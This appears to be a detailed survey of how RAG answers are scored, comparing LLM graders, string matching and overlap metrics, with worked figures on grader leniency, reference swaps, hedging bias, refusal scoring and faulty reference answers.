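*EvidentialRAG* (2026), which tests RAG on conflicting sources, uses a simpler adjustment. People marked 200 answers, and the grader's scores for the full benchmark were shifted by the average difference between its marks and theirs. This raised the reported hallucination rate from 33.1% to 34.8%. A fixed shift is reasonable for one system, but using it to compare systems assumes that the grader's bias is the same for all of them.

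### When the grader treats two models differently

The most serious problem for comparing models arises when s or f differs between them. Here is a constructed case. Model A is right 80% of the time and model B 76%. The grader accepts 89% of the right answers from both, and 13% of A's wrong answers. It accepts 30% of B's wrong answers, perhaps because B writes long answers that mention several possibilities. The reported accuracies are

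A: 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.74

B: 0.76 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.75

The worse model, B, gets the higher score. If the developer estimates s and f from A's answers alone and applies the correction to both models, B's figure becomes 0.81 and its lead grows slightly. The developer can get the right figure for B only by hand-marking a sample of B's answers.

In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer 10,000 HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

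| Generator | Share right by exact match | Right answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Reported by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The grader ranked the three models in the opposite order. The paper's table of grader errors gives the true share as 0.21 for all three, but that can't be right, because the formula then gives 0.45 to 0.52 instead of the reported figures. The shares shown here come from the paper's main results for the system that combined keyword and embedding search, and they reproduce all three reported figures. Applying Qwen's s and f to all three models would put Apertus at 0.40 and Qwen at 0.32.

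Refusals may explain part of the difference in f. Qwen declined to answer 38% of the questions and Apertus 3%. A refusal counts as wrong here, and a grader will rarely mark one as correct.

The true gaps are only a point or two, and some answers counted as wrong may be correct but worded differently, which would make f too high. The prompt also came from a framework for judging relevance, so it may have been more lenient than one that checks answers against a reference. Even so, a developer who used the graded scores would have picked the generator that came last on exact match. Von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 of the grader's verdicts to 200 hand-marked answers from Apertus, which narrowed the 95% interval for the model's accuracy only from 0.125 to 0.115.

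Fiedler found a larger reversal on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same s and f for both models widened that gap to 33 points. PPI++, with a separate sample for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The grader was very poor at this task, with an s − f of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so a good grader with reference answers should distort the comparison far less. Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model, with their margins of error, and making weaker claims when s − f is low or differs between models.

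### Mistakes in the human marks

All these corrections assume the human marks are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that if the human markers make mistakes, s and f measure agreement with them instead of correctness.

Small human error rates can distort f badly. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, the grader is perfect, and the human marker mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The marker then labels 23 answers wrong, including four that are right, which the grader accepts. The grader therefore appears to accept 17% of wrong answers, even though it accepts none.

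If the marker's error rates are known, a similar formula can correct for them, provided that the marker and the grader make mistakes independently. They may not, because an ambiguous question can easily mislead both. A second person who re-marked every answer the first marker called wrong would catch most of the mistakes that inflate f. In this example, that means re-marking only 23 of the 100 answers.

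## Experiments that make LLM graders fail

The error rates in the last section come from ordinary test questions, where the reference answer is usually true and often matches what the grader learned in training. Such questions don't show whether the grader compares answers with the reference or relies on its training. This matters when a company's documents contradict that training, so some researchers have tested graders with references that contradict it too.

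### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (based on Natural Questions), PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (science exam questions), plus 452 from FreshQA, where some answers change over time. They gave each question a second, false reference in two ways. For a random swap, they used the answer to another question in the same dataset, replacing a person with a person or a number with a number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that sounded reasonable, and the researchers kept it only if all 13 graders in the study marked it wrong. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

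One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and a random swap changed it to Bing Russell, an actor. This gives four pairings:

| Reference | System's answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

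The graders used the SimpleQA prompt, which tells them to compare the answer with the reference. Accuracy with the original references is the average over the first two pairings, and accuracy with the swapped references is the average over the last two. A grader that rejects every answer scores 50% on both. A grader that ignores the reference and relies on its own knowledge scores close to 0% with the swapped references.

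The table shows some results for SciQ, in percent. The two middle columns give the share of answers each grader accepted after a random swap, one for answers that matched the new reference and one for answers that contradicted it.

| Grader | Accuracy before and after random swap | Matching answers accepted | Contradicting answers accepted | Accuracy before and after plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
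| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

The graders failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B accepted true answers that contradicted the reference almost twice as often as answers that matched it. GPT-4o and the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B rejected about 85% of each kind, so their verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer matched the reference.

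Random swaps produce references that a real document would rarely contain. Plausible swaps are closer to a real conflict, and they did much less harm. On the three datasets other than SciQ, no open-weight grader lost more than 6 points from a plausible swap, while GPT-4o lost 8 to 13.

### Why the graders overrule the reference

Lee and colleagues tested whether the grader's own knowledge causes the failures. For each grader, they picked questions where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the new reference. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped references then almost disappeared on NQ-Open, so these graders can follow a swapped reference when it matches their own answer.

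The same result suggests that disagreement alone does little damage. On these questions the original reference contradicts the grader's answer, yet the grader followed it about as well as it followed its own answer. The grader's confidence in its answer probably matters more, and two other tests support this. Swapping in one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views did more harm than swapping in one of the 50 with the fewest. On FreshQA, graders followed false references more readily for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

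Larger graders were not reliably better. On NQ-Open, Qwen2.5 lost 24 points with random swaps at 7B, 30 at 32B and 24 at 72B, and lost 1, 3 and 5 points with plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models grow, but in their results GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap, which limits that claim. Graders newer than GPT-5 may do as well, but the study did not test any.

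Reasoning before the verdict also helped some graders much more than others. On SciQ, the 30B Qwen3 model lost 49 points under random swaps without reasoning and 14 with it. The 4B version lost 44 points without reasoning and 40 with it.

### Prompts that did not solve it

The researchers also tried to fix GPT-4o's grading by changing its instructions. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when they swapped the reference.

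| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| Given worked examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 28.4 | 9.2 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 1.9 |

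The explicit instruction helped with every kind of swap but left most of the gap. Having the grader reason first nearly removed the problem for plausible swaps on FreshQA but made grading worse for random swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the grader used its own knowledge to reject the reference. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the answer that matched the reference incorrect.

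The prompt also can't be the only cause. With another published grading prompt, GPT-4o lost 74 points on SciQ's random swaps and 44 on the plausible ones.

### What this means for a RAG test

Many references in a RAG test set may be new to the grader, but most of these are probably harmless. A grader is unlikely to have a strong prior about the warranty on a small company's products, and the results for obscure people and fast-changing facts suggest that it will accept the reference. The same should be true of the fictional companies in *LIT-RAGBench*. The risk is greater if a long-settled fact has recently changed, or if a company uses a common term in its own way, such as a "full-time week" of 32 hours.

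When the documents contradict common knowledge, the grader's errors can reverse a comparison between generators. Suppose there are 100 such questions. Generator A follows the passages and gets all 100 right, while generator B answers from memory and gets all 100 wrong. If Llama 3.3 70B accepts answers at its rates for random swaps on SciQ, A scores 30 and B scores 58. At its rates for plausible swaps, A scores 94 and B about 37, so the order is right but A's lead is too small.

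Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same tendency on a small scale in *Task Matters*. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human marks on 50 answers to questions whose passages could contradict the model's knowledge. The kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, compared with 0.90 between people. If right and wrong answers were equally common, that is a gap of about three answers. In one case, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". GPT-4o rejected an answer that repeated the passage, because the advice was dangerous. Rejecting it broke the grading instructions, but a developer would want to know about such an answer.

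Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models are more prone to overruling a reference, partly because GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when they told it to answer from memory and gave it a plausible passage that disagreed. But in that test GPT-5.2 followed the text in its prompt too closely, which is the opposite of overruling a reference.

LLM graders generally use the reference answer. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), replacing the reference with one for a different question flipped 34% to 50% of verdicts on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers.

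### String matching has no opinion to fall back on

A program that checks whether the answer contains the reference can't fail in this way. If the reference is "Bing Russell", it accepts "Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell" and rejects "Shere Khan". But it makes other errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), it rejected 19 of 115 right answers and accepted 2 of 26 wrong ones.

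Running the string check before the grader would keep the grader from rejecting answers that repeat an unusual reference exactly, but it wouldn't stop the grader from accepting an answer that contradicts the reference.

String matching can also be enough to rank models. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), people marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. The string check's ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.99 with people's ranking, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo's. The models had first seen five sample questions with short answers, which suit string matching.

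### Instructions, scales and the order of options

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 graders without reference answers, on 880 items, using two instructions that meant the same thing, such as asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or whether it was "accurate". Each grader also saw each prompt twice, so the researchers could subtract the verdicts that changed without any rewording. Rewording still lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the drop was larger than the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. The least stable task was rating summaries from 1 to 5, where the effect was about three times as large as on the next least stable task. Within a model family, size did not predict stability.

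Such tests are easy to get wrong. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made consistent graders look unstable.

The wording of the prompt matters less when the reference answer is short. When Ho and colleagues reworded their prompt, the correlation with human marks rose from 0.65 to 0.70 for Mistral 7B and by less than 0.02 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Removing the sample verdicts from the prompt had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.80 for Mistral and 0.88 for Qwen. They call the effect of prompts minimal, which is fair for Qwen but an understatement for Mistral. Thakur and colleagues varied the prompt from 45 to 301 tokens and found a similar difference between graders. With detailed guidelines, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70B Llama 3 models stayed stable or improved slightly,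 while weaker graders got worse. When a question had several accepted answers, their order also affected most of the smaller graders more than the larger ones.

Asking a grader to be strict or lenient can change its marks drastically. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), Mistral Small 24B marked 570 answers from computer science exams. Its marks were on average 2.4 points too low with a neutral prompt, 3.6 too high with a lenient one and 5.9 too low when it was told to be rigorous. With the word "strict" in the prompt, they were 26 points too low, and the researchers classed the run as a refusal to grade.

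*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six LLM graders favoured some rubric options because of their place in the list. It proposes repeating the grading so that each score appears equally often in each position. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the order and labels of the scores usually had a limited effect, but that the score attached to a reference answer shifted marks substantially.

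### Leniency

Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency with two numbers. P_c is the probability that a grader gives the right verdict, and P₊ is the probability that it marks an answer correct in the remaining cases. In the notation of the last section, f = (1 − P_c) × P₊ and s = P_c + f. Their estimates imply these rates:

| Grader | Right answers accepted (s) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
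| Llama 3 70B | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Small general-purpose graders mostly err by accepting wrong answers, while JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to grade, errs by rejecting correct ones. JudgeLM's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.65, no better than Mistral 7B's 0.66, so the special training did not help on this task.

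Incomplete answers were especially hard to catch. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave part of the required answer. Llama 3 70B rejected 97% and 23%. In the travel claim example, a grader like this would probably catch a wrong deadline but miss that the answer leaves out the manager's signature. Some graders also accepted answers with no content. Llama 2 70B passed many replies that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

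### Long answers and hedged answers

Without a reference answer, graders tend to prefer longer answers. A 2026 paper also titled *Judging the Judges* paired 50 answers with padded versions that added no facts. On a scale where 0 means no preference, three graders favoured the padded versions by 0.24 to 0.44.

Giving an LLM grader a reference answer seems to remove most of its bias toward elaborate answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared accuracy on pairs in which the worse answer was the more elaborate one with accuracy on other pairs. When Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter grader, chose between the two answers, its accuracy was 26 points lower on the pairs with the more elaborate worse answer. When it marked each answer against a reference, its accuracy was 1.9 points higher on those pairs.

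Hedging is a problem even with a reference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took GPT-4's answers to 1,000 questions, of which 844 were right, and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The facts stayed the same. These are the shares of the 844 right answers that each grader accepted:

| Grader | Neutral wording | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
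| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

None of the LLM graders gave higher scores for confident wording. Human graders were almost unaffected by either kind of phrase, with accuracies of 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% on a sample of 100 answers.

Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more of the wrong answers, but that doesn't make up for the correct answers it rejected. Based on its error rates, the graded accuracy of the same 1,000 answers is 81% in neutral wording and 64% in hedged wording, while the true figure is 84.4%. A generator that expresses doubt could therefore score lower than a less accurate one that doesn't. Changing the grading prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Llama 3 70B did much better than GPT-4o on hedged answers, so the newer or more expensive grader isn't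 always the safer choice.

### Favouring the grader's own family

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Higher scores alone don't prove bias, because a strong model's answers may deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a grader gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers.

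Graders have less room for favouritism when they are given a reference answer. Ho and colleagues measured how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other graders rejected it. Among answers that failed exact match, this happened in 5.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and under 0.7% for Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen 2 models. The 5.8% may be ordinary leniency, because the measure doesn't include how often Llama 3.1 8B is the only grader to accept another model's answer. Ho and colleagues found even less sign of graders favouring other models in their family.

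Giving a grader a reference answer doesn't always stop it from favouring its own outputs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), models that graded image captions tended to favour their own with or without a reference, and 9 of 12 pairings between different Qwen models showed a preference within the family. This may not carry over to factual questions, which usually have one correct answer, while an image can have many good captions. A developer comparing Qwen and Llama generators can avoid this possible bias by choosing a grader from a third family.

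### Several graders and repeated runs

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* separates a grader's error on an answer into its average over many runs and a random fluctuation around that average. Repeating the grading reduces only the fluctuation. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), graders marked each answer ten times and passed the uncertain cases on for further review. This made the remaining verdicts more reliable but took ten times as much computation. The method can't flag an answer that the grader gets wrong every time.

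Combining different graders helps only if they make different mistakes. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference, Qwen3 30B 14.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 30.3%. These shares add up to 59%, and a majority vote requires two acceptances, so a panel of the three could accept at most 29.5% of these answers, less than Llama 3.3 70B accepted alone.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had the grader answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. Without any reference, their 11 graders had overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Using the grader's own answer raised the correlation between a model's answering ability and its grading ability by 0.35 on average. That makes it easier to choose a grader for general knowledge or mathematics. For questions about private documents,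 the grader's own answer would be a guess unless the grader also had the right passage.

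## What the individual disagreements show

Researchers have looked for the causes of the measures' mistakes by reading answers that a metric and a person, or two automatic measures, scored differently.

### Right answers that score low

In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues collected the 448 answers that people had marked correct but that had an F1 of 0.3 or less, and sorted them by the cause of the low score. These were nearly half of all the correct answers.

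| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer is more elaborate than the reference (60.81%) | "yes" and "yes, he is member of the band" |
| The question is open-ended (10.81%) | "What was the Watergate scandal?" |
| Another name or synonym | "from India" and "Indian nationality" |
| Another notation | "four seasons" and "4 seasons" |
| Another level of detail | "August 25, 1939" and "1939" |
| The question is ambiguous | Who won coach of the year, with no year given |
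| The reference leaves out part of a list | Some of a film's cast |
| Each reference has one item and the answer lists several | States in the north-eastern US |
| The answer gives enough of a long list | Two of an artist's songs, where the reference has six |

One question asks where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, and the reference answer is "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca gave a typical elaborate answer, a full sentence that also names the composer and the city. The sentence contains the whole reference, so its token recall is 1, but the extra words lower its F1 to 0.26.

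Token recall doesn't help with open-ended questions. The reference for the Watergate question describes illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration, while Flan-T5's answer gives the dates and mentions Nixon's resignation. They share only "was", "of", "Nixon" and "administration", so recall is 0.27, close to the average for wrong answers. Open-ended questions were also the most common cause of the GPT-4 grader's errors. Some of these answers are hard for people to judge too. Flan-T5's answer never mentions what the officials did, so a stricter person might have marked it incomplete.

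The percentages depend on the cut-off. The answer "1939" scored against "August 25, 1939" has an F1 of 0.5, so it would not be among the 448. People also find it harder to agree on why an answer is wrong than on whether it is right. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people marking answers to riddles had a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was right, but at most 0.41 on which of 13 types of error it showed.

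### The same causes in newer models

In *The Illusion of Progress*, length was the most frequent cause of ROUGE's errors for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but Janiak and colleagues also describe an error caused only by word choice. The model said that a topographic map shows "elevation", and the reference answer was "relief".

Closed models from late 2025 add explanations too. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares RAG with putting whole documents in the prompt. F1 and a GPT-5 grader ranked the conditions in the same order, but the gap between the two methods on answerable questions was larger in the grader's scores. The paper attributes this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which tend to elaborate on yes/no answers. The elaboration lowers F1 but not the grader's scores.

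The disagreements become rare when a program can find a short final answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open-weight graders, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, re-marked 1,770 results that strict string matching had labelled. They agreed with 95.9% and 96.6% of the labels, respectively. Most of the disagreements came from responses the string matcher could not parse, for example because the model had put its answer line in bold. On the 1,515 results it could parse, both graders agreed with 98.2% of the labels. A developer who controls the output format can therefore avoid many false rejections without a grader, but this works only for questions with short answers.

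### Wrong answers that score high

A wrong answer gets a high overlap score when it repeats the reference with one important change. If the reference is "claims over €500 also need a manager's signature" and the program splits the text at spaces, an answer that only changes "€500" to "€5,000" matches seven of the eight words and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.875.

| Answer | Right? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
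| claims over €300 also need a manager's signature | No | 0.88 |
| claims over €500 also need a director's signature | No | 0.88 |
| claims over €500 do not need a manager's signature | No | 0.82 |
| anything above €500 has to be signed by your manager | Yes | 0.11 |

Lovin (2025), in *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, found real cases of this in a RAG system for sustainability reporting rules. One question asks for the category of a fuel economy metric and how to calculate it. Llama 3.1 8B copied the formula correctly but gave the category as "HC-DI-110a.1" instead of "Quantitative", apparently taking the metric's code from another column of the same table. Its answer scored 0.60 on BLEU and 0.75 on ROUGE-L. A fine-tuned version of the model got both parts right but scored only slightly higher, with 0.65 on BLEU and 0.77 on ROUGE-L.

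Another question was about how distributors can reduce the environmental impact of their logistics. The system gave all four measures in the reference, in slightly different words, but scored only 0.34 on BLEU and 0.57 on ROUGE-L. No single ROUGE-L pass mark would accept this answer and reject the one with the wrong category. ROUGE-L did better when comparing answers to the logistics question alone, where a version that added two invented measures scored 0.28 and a long generic answer scored 0.12.

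Overlap may also mislead when comparing whole models. In *Beyond Case Law*, five models answered real questions about Korean fire-safety law with the correct documents in the prompt. Qwen3 8B had the highest ROUGE-L, 39.0, but the GPT-4o grader accepted only 18.0% of its answers. GPT-4o had a ROUGE-L of 26.5, and the grader accepted 59.0% of its answers. Qwen may have repeated the wording of the regulations while drawing the wrong conclusion. But GPT-4o was grading its own answers as well as Qwen's, and people checked only GPT-4o's answers.

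False acceptances are usually much rarer than false rejections. *CLEV* (2025) found that exact match wrongly rejected 17.0% to 34.7% of answers, depending on the task, and wrongly accepted at most 0.7%. Embedding similarity erred in the other direction, wrongly accepting 17.7% to 29.7% of answers on HotpotQA, because a wrong answer is often on the same topic as the right one.

### Where graders and people disagree

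*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) checked a grader on 200 short answers by Llama 3.1 8B in four languages. The grader rejected 13 correct answers. Five gave only the year of a date, such as "1776" for 4 July 1776, and three added another item, such as "United Kingdom and Ireland" for "United Kingdom". In two cases the reference listed a person's stage name and real name as alternatives, and the grader required both. Two answers used a variant form of a word, and one rounded 114,194 to 114,000.

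Most of these disagreements are about the rules for what counts as correct. If a bare year counts as wrong, the grader agrees with people on 95.5% of the answers. Half of the answers came from a method that gave the model a first token as a cue, and nine of the 13 false rejections were in that half. The grader would therefore tend to understate how much the cue helped.

A disagreement can also cast doubt on the human mark. One question in *Beyond Case Law* asks whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The official answer says that such a ramp may be exempt as a place with outside airflow, and advises asking the fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions, including bathrooms and places with corrosive gas. People marked this answer correct, but the LLM grader marked it wrong. *Beyond Case Law* suggests that the grader penalised the extra detail,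 but the grader's verdict is defensible because the user still wouldn't know which exemption applied. Elsewhere the paper gives the opposite explanation for the grader's false rejections, that the answers were not specific enough.

LLM graders can be too lenient with strong models. In *CulturalRiddles*, two LLM graders both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5.

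### Scoring "I don't know"

Overlap metrics don't measure whether a refusal was the right response. If the reference is a date, "I don't know" scores 0. If the documents lack the answer, the reference may be a sentence such as "I do not have specific information". An equally good refusal, "The documents do not say", shares two words with it and gets a ROUGE-L of 0.36.

*MTRAG* (2025), a set of multi-turn RAG conversations, checks for refusals before any other scoring. A grader that is over 97% accurate decides whether a response is a refusal. A refusal scores 0 if the passages contain the answer and 1 if they don't, and an answer to an unanswerable question scores 0. The usual metrics apply only to answers to answerable questions. *MTRAG-UN* (2026) keeps this scheme and uses the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B as a grader. The table compares several measures, including Brabant's 1-to-5 human rubric.

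| Measure | Refusal, documents contain the answer | Refusal, documents do not contain it | Wrong answer, documents contain the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | About 0 | Depends on the reference's wording | Often above 0 |
| GPT-5 grader in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *MTRAG* | 0 | 1 | The metric's score, often above 0 |
| Brabant's human rubric | 3 | Presumably 5 | 2 |

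ROUGE-L and *MTRAG* can score a wrong guess higher than a refusal, while Brabant's rubric scores the refusal higher. The choice of scoring method affects comparisons between models because some refuse much more often than others. When *MTRAG* supplied only the right passages, or none for unanswerable questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right about whether to answer 88% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 71%, because Llama refused too often.

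Two models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On multiple-choice questions in *Beyond Case Law*, with both of the necessary documents in the prompt, Qwen3 32B got 86.1% right and GPT-4o 85.2%. But Qwen got 9.5% wrong and GPT-4o only 1.3%, because GPT-4o declined to answer 13.4%. After the researchers removed one of the two documents, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 72.1% of the questions and Qwen 54.4%.

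*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) scores models by averaging the share of answerable questions that a model attempts and the share of unanswerable ones that it refuses. On the fire-safety figures, GPT-4o gets 79.3 and Qwen 75.0. A model that always refuses gets 50, as does one that never refuses. The score doesn't measure whether the attempted answers are right, so it can only supplement accuracy. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports precision and recall for both refusals and answers.

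Recognising a refusal can also be difficult. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and a person judged whether 100 responses to unanswerable questions were refusals, and they disagreed on 16. In ten of those cases, only GPT-4o mini labelled the response a refusal. Responses that hedge and then answer anyway could easily cause this.

### Errors in the reference answers

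When a reference answer is wrong, a correct answer will usually fail both the overlap metric and the grader, so reading only the answers on which the two disagree won't reveal the error.

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives examples of faulty reference answers in WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a database. The reference answer for where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". The reference answer for who is president of Peru now is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. An outdated reference can distort a comparison, because a model that answers from old training data might get credit when a system that retrieves current documents does not.

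Such errors are common in the datasets that RAG researchers use. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found problems with up to 30% of the examples in SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, mostly open-ended questions with more valid answers than the datasets list. Some of SQuAD's deliberately unanswerable questions make no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" In *LazyMem* (2026), human checkers found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 questions about long conversations.

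Labels that mark a question as unanswerable can be wrong too. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) examined 100 questions that its method had misclassified and found that 26 had the wrong label. Of the 25 Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable, 11 were mislabelled. The rate would be lower in a random sample. But when an answerable question is labelled unanswerable, a model that answers it correctly gets 0 under *MTRAG*'s rules.

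*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a way to correct the reference answers. The researchers pooled the original reference answers with the answers from every system they were testing, checked each against the evidence, and labelled it a match, debatable or no match. Pooling adds correct answers that the original list missed, and the "debatable" label keeps doubtful cases from counting as errors by default.

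### Sorting answers by overlap and grade

A developer with both scores can sort the answers into four groups and read some of each. Token recall is better than ROUGE-L F1 for the overlap score because it doesn't penalise length.

| Overlap | Grader | Usual reason | Other possible reasons | What to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | The answer is right | It matches a wrong or outdated reference | Compare the answer with the source document |
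| High | Wrong | A copied sentence has a wrong number, name or negation | The grader overruled the reference from its own knowledge, or the answer adds a false claim | Compare each number, name and negation with the reference, and read the grader's explanation |
| Low | Right | The answer is a paraphrase or, if the overlap score is F1, a long one | The grader accepted an incomplete or vague answer | Look for each fact in the reference |
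| Low | Wrong | The retriever missed the passage, or the generator got it wrong or refused | The reference is wrong or gives another level of detail | Search the retrieved passages for the answer, then check the reference against the document |

The groups of disagreements can differ greatly in size. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compared a word matcher with an LLM grader on whether 17,722 facts appeared in generated case notes. The two methods disagreed on 4,779 facts. In 4,586 of these cases, the grader found the fact in wording that the matcher had missed. In 129, the matcher found the words but the grader judged that the note did not convey the fact, and in 64 the grader judged that the note contradicted it. A random sample of the disagreements would contain almost nothing but paraphrases, so it is better to read every answer in a small group and a sample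 from each large one.

The results must then be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a test has 500 answers, and people read 70 of them.

| Overlap | Grader | Answers | Read by people | Marked right by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 150 | 20 | 19 |
| High | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Low | Right | 240 | 20 | 18 |
| Low | Wrong | 100 | 20 | 3 |

People marked 44 of the 70 answers right, or 63%, but this understates the accuracy because the sample contains too many answers from the small groups. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 378 right answers, or 76%, plus or minus roughly 8 points. The grader's figure of 78% is close to this only because its errors nearly cancel out, as it accepted about 32 wrong answers and rejected about 19 right ones.

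If the developer also runs a second grader, it is worth having two people mark each answer on which the graders disagree, because in *CulturalRiddles* people disagreed with each other more often on such answers.
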